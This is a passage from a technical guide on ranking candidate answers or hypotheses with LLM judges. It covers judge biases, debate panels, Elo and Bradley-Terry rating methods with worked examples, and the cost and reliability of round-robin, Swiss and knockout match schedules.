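The prompt must also list the allowed verdicts. A tie option lets the judge report no difference, but judges vary widely in how often they use it. Awuni and colleagues removed Falcon 40B from their main analysis partly because it declared a tie in 88.5 percent of its judgments, compared with an average of 3.4 percent for the other families. Forcing a choice in both presentation orders avoids relying on the judge's own threshold for a tie, because a tie is then recorded only when the two verdicts conflict. This method misses a tie between equally good candidates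 if the judge consistently prefers the style of one of them.

A margin of victory carries more information than a win. The judge can say that A is slightly or much better, and the search might record 0.75 or 1 point for A. But "much better" is a position on a scale, so the judge may use it for nearly every pair or almost never, as happens with single scores. The search can instead use the probability that the model assigns to each verdict, which Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) use as a measure of preference in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. If a judge gives A a 90 percent chance when A comes first and 30 percent when it comes second, the average is 60 percent, whereas plain verdicts would have recorded a tie. However, most of the providers in Norman and colleagues' study don't make these probabilities available. The probabilities also measure how sure the judge is rather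 than how much better the candidate is.

Some replies contain no readable verdict, and ignoring them can distort the results. Shu had seven judges label 600 programs as correct or incorrect, then had them reconsider in rounds after seeing one another's answers. In the first round, at least one judge's reply was unreadable for 277 programs. The judges had originally split four to three on 31.1 percent of those programs, but on only 3.7 percent of the rest. Dropping failed replies would therefore remove a disproportionate share of contested cases. The search should repeat the call with the candidates in the same order, up to a fixed limit, and record any remaining failure as missing, never as a loss. It should count failures separately for each judge, since one judge produced most of the failures in Shu's study.

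### Errors that repetition does not remove

Repeating a match and taking the majority verdict reduces random error, but if bias makes the judge wrong more often than right, repetition makes the wrong verdict more likely. If a judge picks the better candidate with probability 0.7 on each call, and its errors are independent, the majority of eleven calls is right 92 percent of the time. If the weaker candidate is written more confidently, and the judge's bias toward confident writing lowers that probability to 0.4, the majority is right only 25 percent of the time.

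Setting the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's replies, similarly makes verdicts more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. In Yagubyan's tests, it reduced the share of verdicts that differed from the judge's own majority verdict from 13.3 to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9 to 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. Qwen 3 8B had the strongest position bias of the judges in Norman and colleagues' study, but also the highest agreement with itself, at 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

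Swapping the order of the two candidates cancels the judge's position bias because the search records which candidate came first. Swapping can't cancel a bias toward length or style, because a candidate's length and style are the same in either position.

### Length, style and the judge's own writing

A recent study by Norman and colleagues found little length bias in 21 judges. The correlation between the difference in answer length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. But the study used a single set of instructions, and they caution against assuming that the bias has gone. The answers also came from an existing collection, not from a search that had been selecting for the judge's preferences over several generations.

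A judge that seems to prefer longer candidates may instead prefer richer wording. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, the judges chose richly worded speech over a concise version with the same meaning 71 percent of the time, counting ties as half, while human listeners did so about 55 percent of the time. Making the concise recording longer with silence or repetition did not help it win. Limiting the length of candidates would therefore leave part of this preference in place. A better check is to rewrite some candidates in a plainer or richer style, keep the content the same, and see whether the verdicts change.

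Self-preference is harder to measure, because a judge may favour its own answers simply because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) deals with this by comparing the judge's scores with independent judgments of quality. Roytburg and colleagues point out that a judge that gets a question wrong may also be unsure which answer is right, and may pick its own wrong answer for that reason. To control for this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and checked whether the judge favoured its own more. With this control, only about half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant.

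Awuni and colleagues still found that judges preferred answers from their own model family. They compared the support each family's answers received from that family's judge with the support the same answers received from the other three judges. All four judges gave their own family more support, by an average of 6.7 percentage points. The more obvious method, which compares how one judge treats different families, had made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi almost neutral, mainly because Qwen's answers were better.

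If one model writes all the candidates, they should benefit about equally from a judge's preference for that model. The preference matters when several models contribute, or when human-written candidates compete with generated ones. Using a judge from a family that wrote none of the candidates avoids the most direct form of the bias, but may not be enough. Judges in the same study also tended to favour text that was easier for them to predict, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61 percent. The finding is only a correlation, but it raises the possibility that a judge will undervalue an unusual hypothesis even when no other model is involved.

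### Debate before the verdict

Some systems have several models discuss the candidates before a verdict, and Google's Co-Scientist runs some of its matches as debates. Evidence that debate improves accuracy is mixed. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), a survey, reports that a debating panel called ChatEval agreed with human judgments about 10 to 16 percent better than a single judge. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) compared a panel of three debating copies of one model with a single judge on six sets of factual claims. The panel ranged from 8.5 points better to 4.4 points worse, with two reliable gains and one reliable loss. The single judge was a different variant of the model, so debate may not explain all of the difference. In *SLMJury* (2026), every debate did worse than its best member working alone, by 0.69 to 3.29 percent.

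Shu's experiment suggests why agreement after a debate can mislead. On the 291 programs with readable replies throughout, the seven judges were unanimous 39.5 percent of the time before the debate and 95.2 percent after one round, while accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. When judges changed their verdict, they moved towards the majority they were shown 96.3 percent of the time. Persuasion explains little of the rise in agreement, since asking the judges to look again without showing them any other answers produced about 80 percent of it. Disagreement was a useful warning at the start, when the judges were split on two-thirds of the decisions the panel got wrong, but by the third round every wrong decision was unanimous.

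These results mostly concern whether a single answer or claim is correct, so they may not carry over fully to matches between hypotheses. ChatEval judges open-ended answers, which is closer to comparing hypotheses, but it improved on single GPT-4 judges, which are now old. A debate between advocates for each candidate can also let an eloquent argument beat a correct one, as *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) notes.

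If seven judges each give an independent verdict and then debate for three rounds, the match takes 28 calls, and the later prompts are longer because they include the other judges' arguments. A single judge could compare 14 pairs in both orders with the same number of calls. A search that uses debate should save the independent verdicts before the debate starts, and should test debate against the same number of separate calls on a sample of its own candidates.

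## How to turn match results into Elo or Bradley-Terry ratings

Counting wins is the simplest way to rank candidates after their matches, but three wins over weak opponents may mean less than two over strong ones. Elo and Bradley-Terry ratings both adjust for opponents' strength, using the same formula for the chance that one candidate beats another.

### The Elo update

Every candidate starts with the same rating, such as 1200. The number is arbitrary, because only differences between ratings matter. Before each match, the system calculates a candidate's expected score:

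expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

Here *D* is the opponent's rating minus the candidate's own. Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, and a lead of 400 points gives odds of 10 to 1. After the match, the rating changes:

new rating = old rating + *K* × (actual score − expected score)

The actual score is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a tie. *K* is a constant that determines how far one result can move a rating.

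Suppose a newcomer rated 1200 beats a candidate rated 1400, with *K* = 32. The newcomer's expected score was 1 / (1 + 10^0.5), or 0.24, so it gains 32 × 0.76 = 24.3 points and the opponent loses the same number. The newcomer would have gained 8.3 points for a tie and lost 7.7 for a loss.

### The Bradley-Terry fit

If candidates *i* and *j* have strengths θᵢ and θⱼ, the Bradley-Terry probability that *i* beats *j* is

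*p*ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

This is the Elo expectation on a different scale. A gap of 400 Elo points equals a gap of ln 10, or about 2.30, in strength, so one unit of strength is about 174 Elo points.

If *w*ᵢⱼ is the number of times *i* beat *j*, the fit maximises the logarithm of the results' probability, called the log-likelihood:

ℓ = Σ [*w*ᵢⱼ ln *p*ᵢⱼ + *w*ⱼᵢ ln(1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)]

with one term for each pair. A tie can count as half a win for each side. At the maximum of ℓ, every candidate's expected number of wins equals the number it actually won.

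For example, suppose A, B and C meet four times per pair, and A beats B, B beats C and A beats C by three matches to one each. A has won six of its eight matches, B four and C two. The results are symmetrical around B, so let B's strength be 0, A's *a* and C's −*a*. A's expected wins must add up to six:

4 / (1 + e^−*a*) + 4 / (1 + e^−2*a*) = 6

The solution is *a* = 0.756, which gives ratings of about +131, 0 and −131 Elo points. With these ratings, A has a 68 percent chance of beating B and an 82 percent chance of beating C, although A won 75 percent of its matches against each. No set of strengths reproduces all three results exactly, because if A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at the same odds, A should beat C at 9 to 1, not the observed 3 to 1.

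This simplification lets the model work with few matches. Twenty candidates form 190 pairs, and the model describes all of them with 19 independent numbers. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that the same simplification prevents the model from representing circular preferences.

The Elo update is a small gradient step on the log-likelihood of a single match, with *K* as the step size. The derivative of that log-likelihood with respect to a candidate's strength is the candidate's actual score minus its expected score. Szczecinski (2026), in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, shows that this equivalence is exact only for the logistic curve used here. Arpad Elo's original version used a normal curve, so its updates only approximated gradient steps.

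Standard software can fit the model as a logistic regression. Each match is a row with +1 in the column of the candidate shown first, −1 in the column of the one shown second, and zeros elsewhere, and the outcome is whether the first candidate won. If the search varies the presentation order, the coefficient on an extra column of ones estimates the judge's position bias, as sports models do for home advantage. A judge that picks one position 69 percent of the time in even matches, as Qwen 3 8B did in Norman and colleagues' tests, gives the candidate in that position an advantage of roughly 139 Elo points. The correction assumes that the bias is about equally strong for every pair.

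### Match order and the choice of *K*

Elo ratings depend on the order of the matches. Suppose A and B start with equal ratings and play four matches with *K* = 32, of which A wins three. A finishes 63 points ahead if its loss comes first, but 48 points ahead if it comes last. Each update partly overwrites the earlier ones, so recent results count for more. An unpenalised Bradley-Terry fit gives a gap of 191 points in either order. Both Elo gaps are much smaller because four updates cannot move the ratings far from their starting values.

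A candidate's first match is as informative as its last, so recent results don't need more weight. A hypothesis or a prompt stays the same until the search revises it, and the revised version is a new candidate. Giving more weight to recent results makes sense for chess players because their skill changes.

Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested in *Elo Uncovered* how much match order affects the Elo ratings of language models, which also stay the same between matches. They simulated 1,000 matches between two models, shuffled the results into different orders and recalculated the ratings each time. The ratings were stable when the better model won at least 60 percent of the matches. When its win rate was close to 50 percent, the ranking from a single order was unreliable, and a larger *K* made it even less reliable. A win rate of 51 percent means a gap of only 7 Elo points, while one match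 between equally rated candidates changes the gap by 32 points if *K* is 32.

Human verdicts on real models showed the same pattern. A 64 to 36 percent result between two Flan models produced a consistent ranking, but a 51 to 49 percent result between two Dolly models did not. Boubdir and colleagues recommend averaging the ratings over at least 100 match orders, which requires no extra judge calls.

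Averaging ratings over match orders does not correct a badly chosen *K*. In another of their simulations, A beat B in 75 percent of matches, B beat C in 51 percent, and A and C never met. With *K* = 1, the averages over 100 orders wrongly put C above B, at 1361 to 1343, because C's rating had not yet fallen far enough from its starting value of 1400. With *K* = 16, the averages were 1526 for A, 1341 for B and 1333 for C, close to the ratings of about 1530, 1339 and 1332 that a Bradley-Terry fit to the win rates would give.

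A larger *K* makes ratings settle faster but leaves more lasting noise. Szczecinski gives approximate formulas for both effects, where *s* is 174 on the usual Elo scale. Under a fixed *K*, a rating keeps fluctuating with a variance of about *sK*/2. For *K* = 32, that is a standard deviation of 53 points. The effect of the starting value shrinks to 37 percent of its original size after 4*s*/*K* matches, or about 22 matches, and the rating needs two to three times that many to settle. Halving *K* reduces the standard deviation to 37 points but doubles the settling time.

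Few candidates in a search play that many matches. With *K* = 32, a candidate's rating moves only 17 percent of the way from its starting value to its proper one after four matches, and about 40 percent after eleven, the number a candidate plays in one generation of HypoEvolve. Szczecinski found the same problem in six years of the men's football ranking, where the ratings of most national teams had not converged.

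Lowering *K* as matches accumulate reduces the noise. In tests on Chatbot Arena votes, *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (2025) found that a decreasing *K* gave much smoother ratings, although bias in the predicted win rates took longer to disappear. *AutoSG* uses a *K* of 192 for a candidate's first match, 112 after ten matches and 64 after forty. Its *K* stays above 32, so some fluctuation remains. It also gives each rating a rough confidence interval, based on a deviation that falls by 5 percent after every match until it reaches 30 points. That floor is probably too low, since a *K* of 32 by itself causes fluctuations of about 53 points.

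A search can avoid these problems by storing its match results and fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all of them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends Bradley-Terry when the full match history is available.

### Undefeated candidates and separate groups

An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit fails when a candidate has won every match. Glickman (2026), in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*, gives the example of a player who beats another five times out of five. If *p* is the first player's probability of winning, the likelihood is proportional to *p*^5, which is highest at *p* = 1. That requires an infinite difference in strength, but five wins are not enough evidence that the other player could never win.

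Undefeated candidates are common in a search because each one plays few matches. If 20 equally good candidates play four matches each, on average more than one will win all four by luck, and more than one will lose all four. The problem is even worse in a round robin if the judge always prefers the better candidate, because every candidate then beats all those below it and none of the gaps between ratings has a finite estimate.

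Finite estimates exist only if, for every way of dividing the candidates into two groups, some candidate in each group has beaten a candidate in the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) describes the same condition as a network with an arrow from each winner to the loser, where every candidate can be reached from every other by following the arrows.

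Regularisation solves the problem by pulling the strengths toward one another. A ridge penalty subtracts λΣθ² from the log-likelihood, where a larger λ pulls harder. Glickman describes two alternatives that add imaginary results. One gives each player in every pair δ extra wins over the other. The second gives each candidate ρ wins and ρ losses against a phantom player whose strength is fixed at zero. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) adds one imaginary win and one imaginary loss per player, which guarantees a finite solution.

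The size of the penalty can change the ranking. *OpenDeepThink* uses a very weak ridge penalty, roughly equivalent to a fiftieth of a win and a fiftieth of a loss against the phantom player. Consider two candidates in such a system. X wins all four of its matches against opponents rated 347 points below average, while Y wins three of four against average opponents. If the opponents' ratings are held fixed, the two penalties give these results:

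| Penalty | X (4–0, weak opponents) | Y (3–1, average opponents) |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge penalty from *OpenDeepThink* | +506 | +188 |
| Phantom player, ρ = 1 | +101 | +120 |

The phantom player gives the more sensible order, because an average candidate would win all four of X's matches about 60 percent of the time but at least three of Y's four only 31 percent of the time. With so few matches per candidate, a penalty of about one imaginary win and one imaginary loss seems safer than a penalty just large enough to make the fit work.

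Glickman suggests choosing δ from the probability *q* that A would beat B again, given that A won their only match and nothing else is known about them. Then δ = (1 − *q*) / (2*q* − 1). A search can estimate *q* by repeating a sample of matches. If the first winner wins again 85 percent of the time, δ is about 0.21. Repeated verdicts may also agree because of a shared bias, in which case this estimate of δ is too small.

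Imaginary matches added to every pair can outweigh the real ones in a large pool. With δ = 0.21 and 20 candidates, each candidate gets about eight imaginary matches, compared with the four real ones it plays per generation in *OpenDeepThink*. The phantom player adds the same number of imaginary matches per candidate regardless of pool size.

Another way to choose the penalty is cross-validation, which fits the model to some of the matches and tests how well it predicts the rest. Glickman warns that very small sets of results may not contain enough information for this.

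A penalty can also hide a missing connection between groups of candidates. If a search compares candidates only within their own generation, and no candidate carries over, the results don't show which generation is better. A fit with a penalty still returns ratings, but it centres each generation on zero, so the best candidate of a poor generation may look as good as the best of a strong one. Elo has the same problem, since each separate group keeps its average starting rating.

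The search should therefore check that a chain of matches connects every pair of candidates before it fits the model. A single match can connect two groups, but the estimated rating difference between them then depends entirely on that one verdict.

### How precise a rating is

The curvature of the log-likelihood gives a rough standard error for a candidate's strength. Each match adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the information about that strength. Against an opponent of similar strength, *p* is close to one half, so each match adds about one quarter. After *d* such matches, the information is about *d*/4. The variance is roughly the inverse, 4/*d*, so the standard error is roughly 2/√*d*.

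After 20 even matches, the estimated rating gap has a variance of 0.2 and a standard error of about 0.45 in log-odds, or 78 Elo points. With a true gap of that size, the better candidate wins 61 percent of the time. The standard error is 174 points after four matches and 105 after eleven, and halving it takes four times as many matches. Uneven matches are less informative. A match that one side has a 90 percent chance of winning adds only 0.09 to the Fisher information, compared with 0.25 for an even match.

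The error in the difference between two ratings is about √2 times the error in a single rating, or 110 points after 20 matches each. In a pool of twelve where each pair has played once, it is nearly 150 points. Many candidates just above the cut-off for survival will therefore be indistinguishable from those just below it.

*OpenDeepThink* gives each candidate ten matches in the final round instead of four, which reduces the standard error from 174 to 110 points. On the hardest problems, the share of top-rated programs that passed rose from 42 to 50 percent, a difference of about five problems. The paper attributes the rise to the extra matches, but the search also revised the programs once more before that round, so better programs may explain part of it.

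The formula assumes that the verdicts are independent. If the judge gives the same answer every time it sees a pair, twenty repetitions contain no more information than one. The standard error also leaves out bias, so a judge that favours confident writing will shift the ratings without increasing their standard errors.

Bootstrapping is an alternative that also works for Elo. The procedure in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* draws matches from the record at random, with replacement, and recalculates the ratings from scratch. It repeats this 1,000 times and reports the middle 95 percent of each candidate's ratings. Bootstrapping is less reliable for undefeated candidates, because they stay undefeated in every resample. If the penalty was chosen by cross-validation, Glickman advises repeating the cross-validation in each resample, because the usual standard errors ignore that step.

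Noise in the ratings distorts predicted win probabilities as well as rankings. It tends to exaggerate the gaps between ratings, which makes the probabilities too extreme. In Szczecinski's simulations of settled Elo ratings, predictions were best when the gaps were divided by about 1.13 for *K* = 20 and 1.45 for *K* = 60. Before the ratings settle, the gaps can instead be too small, which makes the probabilities too close to 50%.

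### Which method suits a changing pool

| Method | What the search stores | Main weakness | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | Wins and matches for each candidate | Ignores the strength of opponents | A full round robin |
| Elo with fixed *K* | Current ratings | Depends on order and keeps fluctuating | A long stream of matches without a stored record |
| Bradley-Terry with a penalty | Every match result | Needs refitting when results arrive | Most searches that work in generations |
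| Glicko or TrueSkill | A rating and its uncertainty for each candidate | More settings to choose | Continuous searches where some candidates have played far more than others |

In a round robin where every pair meets equally often, win rates and Bradley-Terry strengths always give the same order. Every candidate faces the same opposition, so one with more wins must have a higher strength. HypoEvolve compares every pair in its pool, so fitting Bradley-Terry to a single generation's results cannot change the ranking by win rate. Xiong and colleagues describe an earlier study in which the two methods performed almost identically when all pairs were compared, while Bradley-Terry was slightly but consistently better when only some were.

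With Bradley-Terry, the search can also refit the model to every match so far each time the pool changes. This includes matches involving discarded candidates, which help connect the generations. *OpenDeepThink* uses only the current generation's matches, although its best candidates carry over unchanged and their earlier results are still valid. Keeping those results would double the evidence on a candidate by its second generation. Refitting usually takes a fraction of a second for a few hundred candidates, whereas a typical judge call in *OpenDeepThink* took about 200 seconds.

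Some evidence favours Elo. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (2024) shows that when the Bradley-Terry model holds, Elo learns the strengths at a rate competitive with the best methods. *Tournament of Prompts* cites a study of Chatbot Arena in which Elo was more robust than both Bradley-Terry and win rates. But Chatbot Arena collects a long stream of votes from many people, while a search usually has a few matches per candidate and a single judge. Elo is most useful when matches finish continuously and the search needs an updated rating after each one.

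With a constant *K*, older matches lose influence on an Elo rating at the same rate however many a candidate has played. *Tournament of Prompts* uses a constant *K* in its algorithm, so it is wrong when it also argues that the ratings of long-standing candidates become "sticky" because old matches dilute recent ones. Ratings do become harder to move in a Bradley-Terry fit or when *K* decreases, but that is desirable for a candidate that doesn't change.

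Glicko and TrueSkill extend Elo by tracking how uncertain each rating is. A new candidate's rating changes more after each match than an established candidate's, so the two don't have to share one *K*. The search can also use the uncertainty to decide which candidates need more matches. A search that already refits a Bradley-Terry model can calculate standard errors for the same purpose, so it gains less from switching.

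All of these methods can underrate newcomers. In later generations, the full record includes many weak candidates that the search has discarded, so a rating of zero may be well below the current pool's average. A penalty that pulls every rating toward zero will then underrate a good newcomer with few matches. It would be fairer to pull the newcomer's rating toward the current pool's average or its parents' ratings. Elo has the same problem when all newcomers start at the same rating. *Tournament of Prompts* starts every new prompt at 1000 and reserves some places for newcomers in each generation.

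## How to choose which candidates meet, and what it costs

The number of judge calls in a generation depends mostly on the schedule, the rule that decides which candidates meet. For 16 candidates, common schedules take from 15 to 240 calls. Schedules also differ in which ranks they determine, so the choice depends on whether the search needs one winner or several survivors.

### Round robins and random opponents

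A round robin among 16 candidates takes 120 judge calls, one for each pair, or 240 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Many of those calls compare candidates of clearly different quality.

A schedule that uses fewer matches gives each candidate a fixed number of random opponents. The program shuffles the candidates, pairs the first with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, then reshuffles and repeats, skipping pairs that have already met. With 16 candidates and no repeated pairs, four shuffles give each candidate four opponents in 32 matches.

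Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, tested how many opponents each candidate needs. Language models wrote 16 answers to each question in GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, and the program picked the answer with the highest average win rate. Accuracy levelled off at about four or five opponents per answer, close to the accuracy of a full round robin. A search that has to rank its whole pool probably needs more, because this test only required picking one correct answer when several of the 16 may be correct. Their algorithm draws opponents separately for each candidate and counts each result for one side only, so four opponents per candidate take 64 calls, or half that if each result counts for both sides.

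### Swiss schedules

A Swiss schedule uses earlier results to choose later matches. The program pairs candidates at random in the first round. After each round, it sorts them by wins and pairs neighbours that haven't met. If the number of candidates is odd, one sits out each round and usually gets a free win. Five rounds among 16 candidates take 40 matches.

Avoiding rematches can leave some candidates without an opponent in late rounds. *SABER-Math* (2026), which ranks 150 items this way, pairs items from the lowest score up and allows some to stay unpaired. The unpaired items will tend to be near the top, because the program reaches those last. A search should start from the top instead, since the best candidates matter most.

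Swiss schedules rank the best and worst candidates more reliably than those in the middle. *The efficacy-competitiveness frontier in the Swiss system* (2026) cites a result that, with eight players and three rounds in which the better player always wins, the first and last places are correct but the middle ones are not. With 16 candidates and four such rounds, one candidate finishes with four wins, four with three, six with two, four with one and one with none. A search that keeps the top eight would have to choose three of the six candidates with two wins.

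The usual tie-break is the Buchholz score, which adds up the wins of a candidate's opponents. Triantafyllidis and colleagues use it, as does *ArenaRL* (2026), a method for training AI agents by ranking their attempts at a task. A Swiss schedule gives stronger candidates harder opponents. A Bradley-Terry fit is better because it corrects every candidate's rating for this, while the Buchholz score only affects the order of tied candidates.

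*HumorRank* (2026) compared Swiss schedules with a round robin in ranking nine language models by how funny their writing was. After a round robin of 36 pairs per prompt, two judges disagreed about the order of roughly two of the 36 pairs of models. With a Swiss schedule of 12 pairs per prompt, they disagreed about 2.5 on average, and with eight pairs, about 3.5. The models competed on many prompts, so each played far more matches than a candidate does in a search. Agreement between judges doesn't show that either is right. *PsychePass* (2026), which ranks models by their skill as therapists, found that four Swiss rounds gave nearly the same ranking as a round robin for about half the cost.

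For a fixed number of rounds, a larger pool plays a smaller share of the matches in a round robin. *R* rounds among *N* candidates take *R*/(*N* − 1) of those matches, which is a third for five rounds among 16 candidates and 5 percent for five rounds among 100. Triantafyllidis and colleagues hold up to five rounds among ten candidates, or at most 25 of the 45 possible matches, and repeat the tournament at eleven points during training.

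Swiss pairing may not reduce the number of comparisons in a very small pool. *Reconstruction* (2026) holds three Swiss rounds among four research hypotheses and avoids rematches, so every pair meets once, as in a round robin. Two judges each vote in both presentation orders, so ranking the four hypotheses takes 24 calls. With the same voting rule, five Swiss rounds among 16 candidates would take 160 calls, more than the 120 needed for a round robin with one call per pair.

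The quality of Swiss pairings depends on the early results used to make them, and Elo ratings depend on the order of matches. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) therefore tried several random rounds before the Swiss ones. In its simulations, splitting the rounds evenly between random and Swiss gave better results on average.

### Knockouts

A knockout takes the fewest matches. The program pairs the candidates at random, drops each loser and repeats until one candidate remains. Every match removes one candidate, so 16 candidates need 15 matches over four rounds.

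A single wrong verdict can eliminate the best candidate. If that candidate wins each match with probability 0.8, it wins all four matches with probability 0.8⁴, or 0.41. Best-of-three matches raise its chance of winning each round to 0.896 and its chance of winning the tournament to 0.64, but they require up to 45 calls.

This improvement depends on the judge's errors being independent. If the judge repeated its mistakes each time it saw the same pair, longer matches would leave the chance at 0.41.

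A round robin uses its calls on different opponents instead. Suppose the best of 16 candidates beats each of the others with probability 0.8, and the others are equally good. It then finishes first in a round robin a little over three times in four. Errors that repeat whenever the same pair meets don't change this, because each pair meets only once, but errors shared across many pairs would still do harm. A knockout with best-of-seven matches takes at most 105 calls. It finds the best candidate 87 percent of the time if errors are independent, but only 41 percent if they repeat throughout a match.

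A knockout also ranks candidates below first place poorly. Even with a perfect judge, the second-best of 16 candidates has only an 8 in 15 chance of reaching the final, because it loses earlier if the draw puts it in the same half as the best. Knockouts are therefore better for choosing a final answer than for choosing survivors.

Seeding reduces this problem by using a preliminary ranking to keep strong candidates apart until late rounds. *ArenaRL* compared a seeded knockout with double elimination, in which a candidate leaves after its second loss. Both used about two comparisons per candidate. Double elimination started from a random draw and produced the less accurate ranking, even though a candidate can survive one bad verdict.

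### Calls, reading and waiting time

Counting calls understates the cost of matches compared with single scores, because each match puts two candidates in the prompt. These are the costs for 16 candidates:

| Schedule | Judge calls | Candidates read | Rounds in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pointwise pass | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| Knockout | 15 | 30 | 4 |
| Four random opponents each | 32 | 64 | 1 |
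| Five Swiss rounds | 40 | 80 | 5 |
| Round robin | 120 | 240 | 1 |
| Round robin, both orders | 240 | 480 | 1 |

The numbers in the last column affect how long the search waits. Calls within a round can run at the same time, but a Swiss or knockout round can't start until the previous one has finished. If a call takes 200 seconds, as it typically did in *OpenDeepThink*, a round robin finishes in just over three minutes and five Swiss rounds take nearly 17. If the provider allows only eight calls at once, the round robin takes 50 minutes and the Swiss schedule still takes 17.

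### What theory guarantees for knockouts

Chen and colleagues proved that a knockout can become as reliable as desired under two conditions. Each new candidate must have some chance *g* of being correct, and the judge must prefer the correct candidate with probability *c* > 0.5 in every pair of one correct and one incorrect candidate. If the judge compares each pair *K* times and the majority decides, then

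chance of failure ≤ (1 − *g*)^*N* + ⌈log₂ *N*⌉ e^(−2*K*(*c* − 0.5)²)

The first term is the chance that none of the *N* candidates is correct. The second is an upper bound on the chance that a correct candidate loses in any round. The brackets around log₂ *N* round it up to a whole number of rounds.

This bound is very cautious. With *g* = 0.2, *c* = 0.8 and 16 candidates, the first term is only 0.03, but the second is 1.95 at four comparisons per pair, so the bound guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing 90 percent success takes 23 comparisons per pair, or 345 judge calls.

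Their second result tracks the share of correct candidates from round to round. If a share *p* is correct in one round, the share in the next is at least

*p* + (2*c*ₖ − 1)(*p* − *p*²)

where *c*ₖ is the judge's accuracy after a majority vote of *K* calls. With *p* = 0.2 at the start and single calls that are right 80 percent of the time, the share rises to 30, 42, 57 and finally 71 percent over four rounds. The winner is thus correct 71 percent of the time, well above the 41 percent chance that one particular candidate wins, because about three of the 16 are correct and any of them will do. A pool of 64 raises the figure to 92 percent. So the fragility of a knockout matters less when the search needs a good candidate and not the single best one.

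The condition on *c* fails if the judge consistently prefers even one incorrect candidate. Chen and colleagues therefore also analysed ranking by average win rate against random opponents. This method only requires some correct candidates to have a higher average win rate than every incorrect one, so the judge can get particular pairs wrong. Its bound is even more conservative. If the win rates differ by 0.3, guaranteeing 90 percent success takes nearly a thousand candidates with nearly a thousand opponents each. Ranking by win rate can also choose a wrong answer where a knockout would not, because a wrong answer that easily beats other wrong answers may have a higher win rate than a right answer that narrowly beats all the wrong ones.

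In the experiments, both methods worked with far fewer calls than the bounds require. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, both from 2024, together wrote and judged the answers. Their knockout's accuracy on GPQA rose from 45 to 55 percent as the pool grew to 64 answers. A knockout and a round robin performed about equally well when given the same answers, although for 16 answers the round robin used 480 judge calls and the knockout used 60.

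Larger pools helped every set-up on engineering questions, but on philosophy questions the benefit depended on the model. The paper suggests that a judge gains little from comparing two lines of reasoning side by side if it lacks the relevant knowledge. A judge of new scientific hypotheses may often lack that knowledge.

### Why close matches are the most informative

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a match reveals the most about two candidates' strengths when they are nearly equal. If a candidate's strength rises by 0.1, its chance of beating a previously equal opponent goes from 50 to 52.5 percent, but its chance of beating an opponent it already beats 90 percent of the time goes only to 90.9 percent. The result of the second match therefore provides little evidence of the change.

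Each match adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the information about a candidate's strength, where *p* is the candidate's probability of winning. This is because *p* changes with strength at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*), which is also the variance of a single result, and the information is the square of the rate divided by the variance. An even match adds 0.25, while a match that one side wins 99 percent of the time adds about 0.01, so it takes about 25 such lopsided matches to provide as much information as one even match.

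If eight of 16 candidates survive, it doesn't matter which of the two weakest is better. The most useful matches are between close candidates near the cut-off, though Brocai and Becker argue that even there, getting near-equals in the wrong order does little harm. Position and style influence the judge most when candidates are close, so a search could save calls by using both presentation orders only for close pairs.

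The program can't identify closely matched candidates until each has played a few matches, so schedules that pair such candidates usually begin by giving every candidate a fixed minimum number of matches.

### V1: minimum coverage, then Swiss refinement

Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, have a model compare its own solutions to programming and mathematics problems. The number of matches is fixed at one, two or three times the number of candidates, and the schedule has two phases:

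1. **Coverage.** Each candidate meets at least two different opponents. The program starts with the candidates that have met the fewest and pairs each with the available candidate whose score is closest. All scores start equal, and the first pairings are random.
2. **Swiss refinement.** The program sorts the candidates by score and works down the list, pairing each with the closest of the next eight. It then updates the scores and repeats until it has used all its matches.

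The paper's text restricts the second phase to pairs that haven't met. Its pseudocode applies this rule only to break ties between opponents with equally close scores, so a program that follows the pseudocode may use calls on rematches. With 16 candidates, the coverage phase takes about 16 matches, which leaves 32 for refinement at the largest budget. All 48 matches need at least six sequential rounds.

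In each match, the judge rates both solutions from 1 to 10, and the higher rating wins. The margin determines how much the result counts:

weight = max(|rating₁ − rating₂| / 9, 0.1)

A candidate's score is its weighted share of wins, with a tie counting as half. If it wins one match by 9 to 3 and loses another by 7 to 6, the weights are 0.67 and 0.11, and its score is 0.86, compared with an unweighted win rate of 0.5.

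This score doesn't account for opponents' strength, which is a weakness when the schedule gives good candidates harder opponents. The weighting also works partly against the pairing rule. The schedule pairs closely matched candidates because their comparisons are informative, but a narrow verdict may count for only a tenth as much as the most one-sided one. The lower weight makes sense if narrow verdicts mostly reflect noise or bias.

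With 16 solutions per problem, V1 chose better than single scoring did. On CodeContests, a set of programming problems, accuracy rose from 66.1 to 73.3 percent for GPT-OSS-20B and from 39.4 to 46.1 percent for Qwen3-4B. V1 can use three times as many judge calls as single scoring, so Singh and colleagues also compared the two methods using the same total number of calls. With 64 calls, Qwen3-4B averaged 45 percent across the programming benchmarks when it wrote 16 solutions and held 48 matches, and about 33 percent when it wrote 32 solutions and scored each once.

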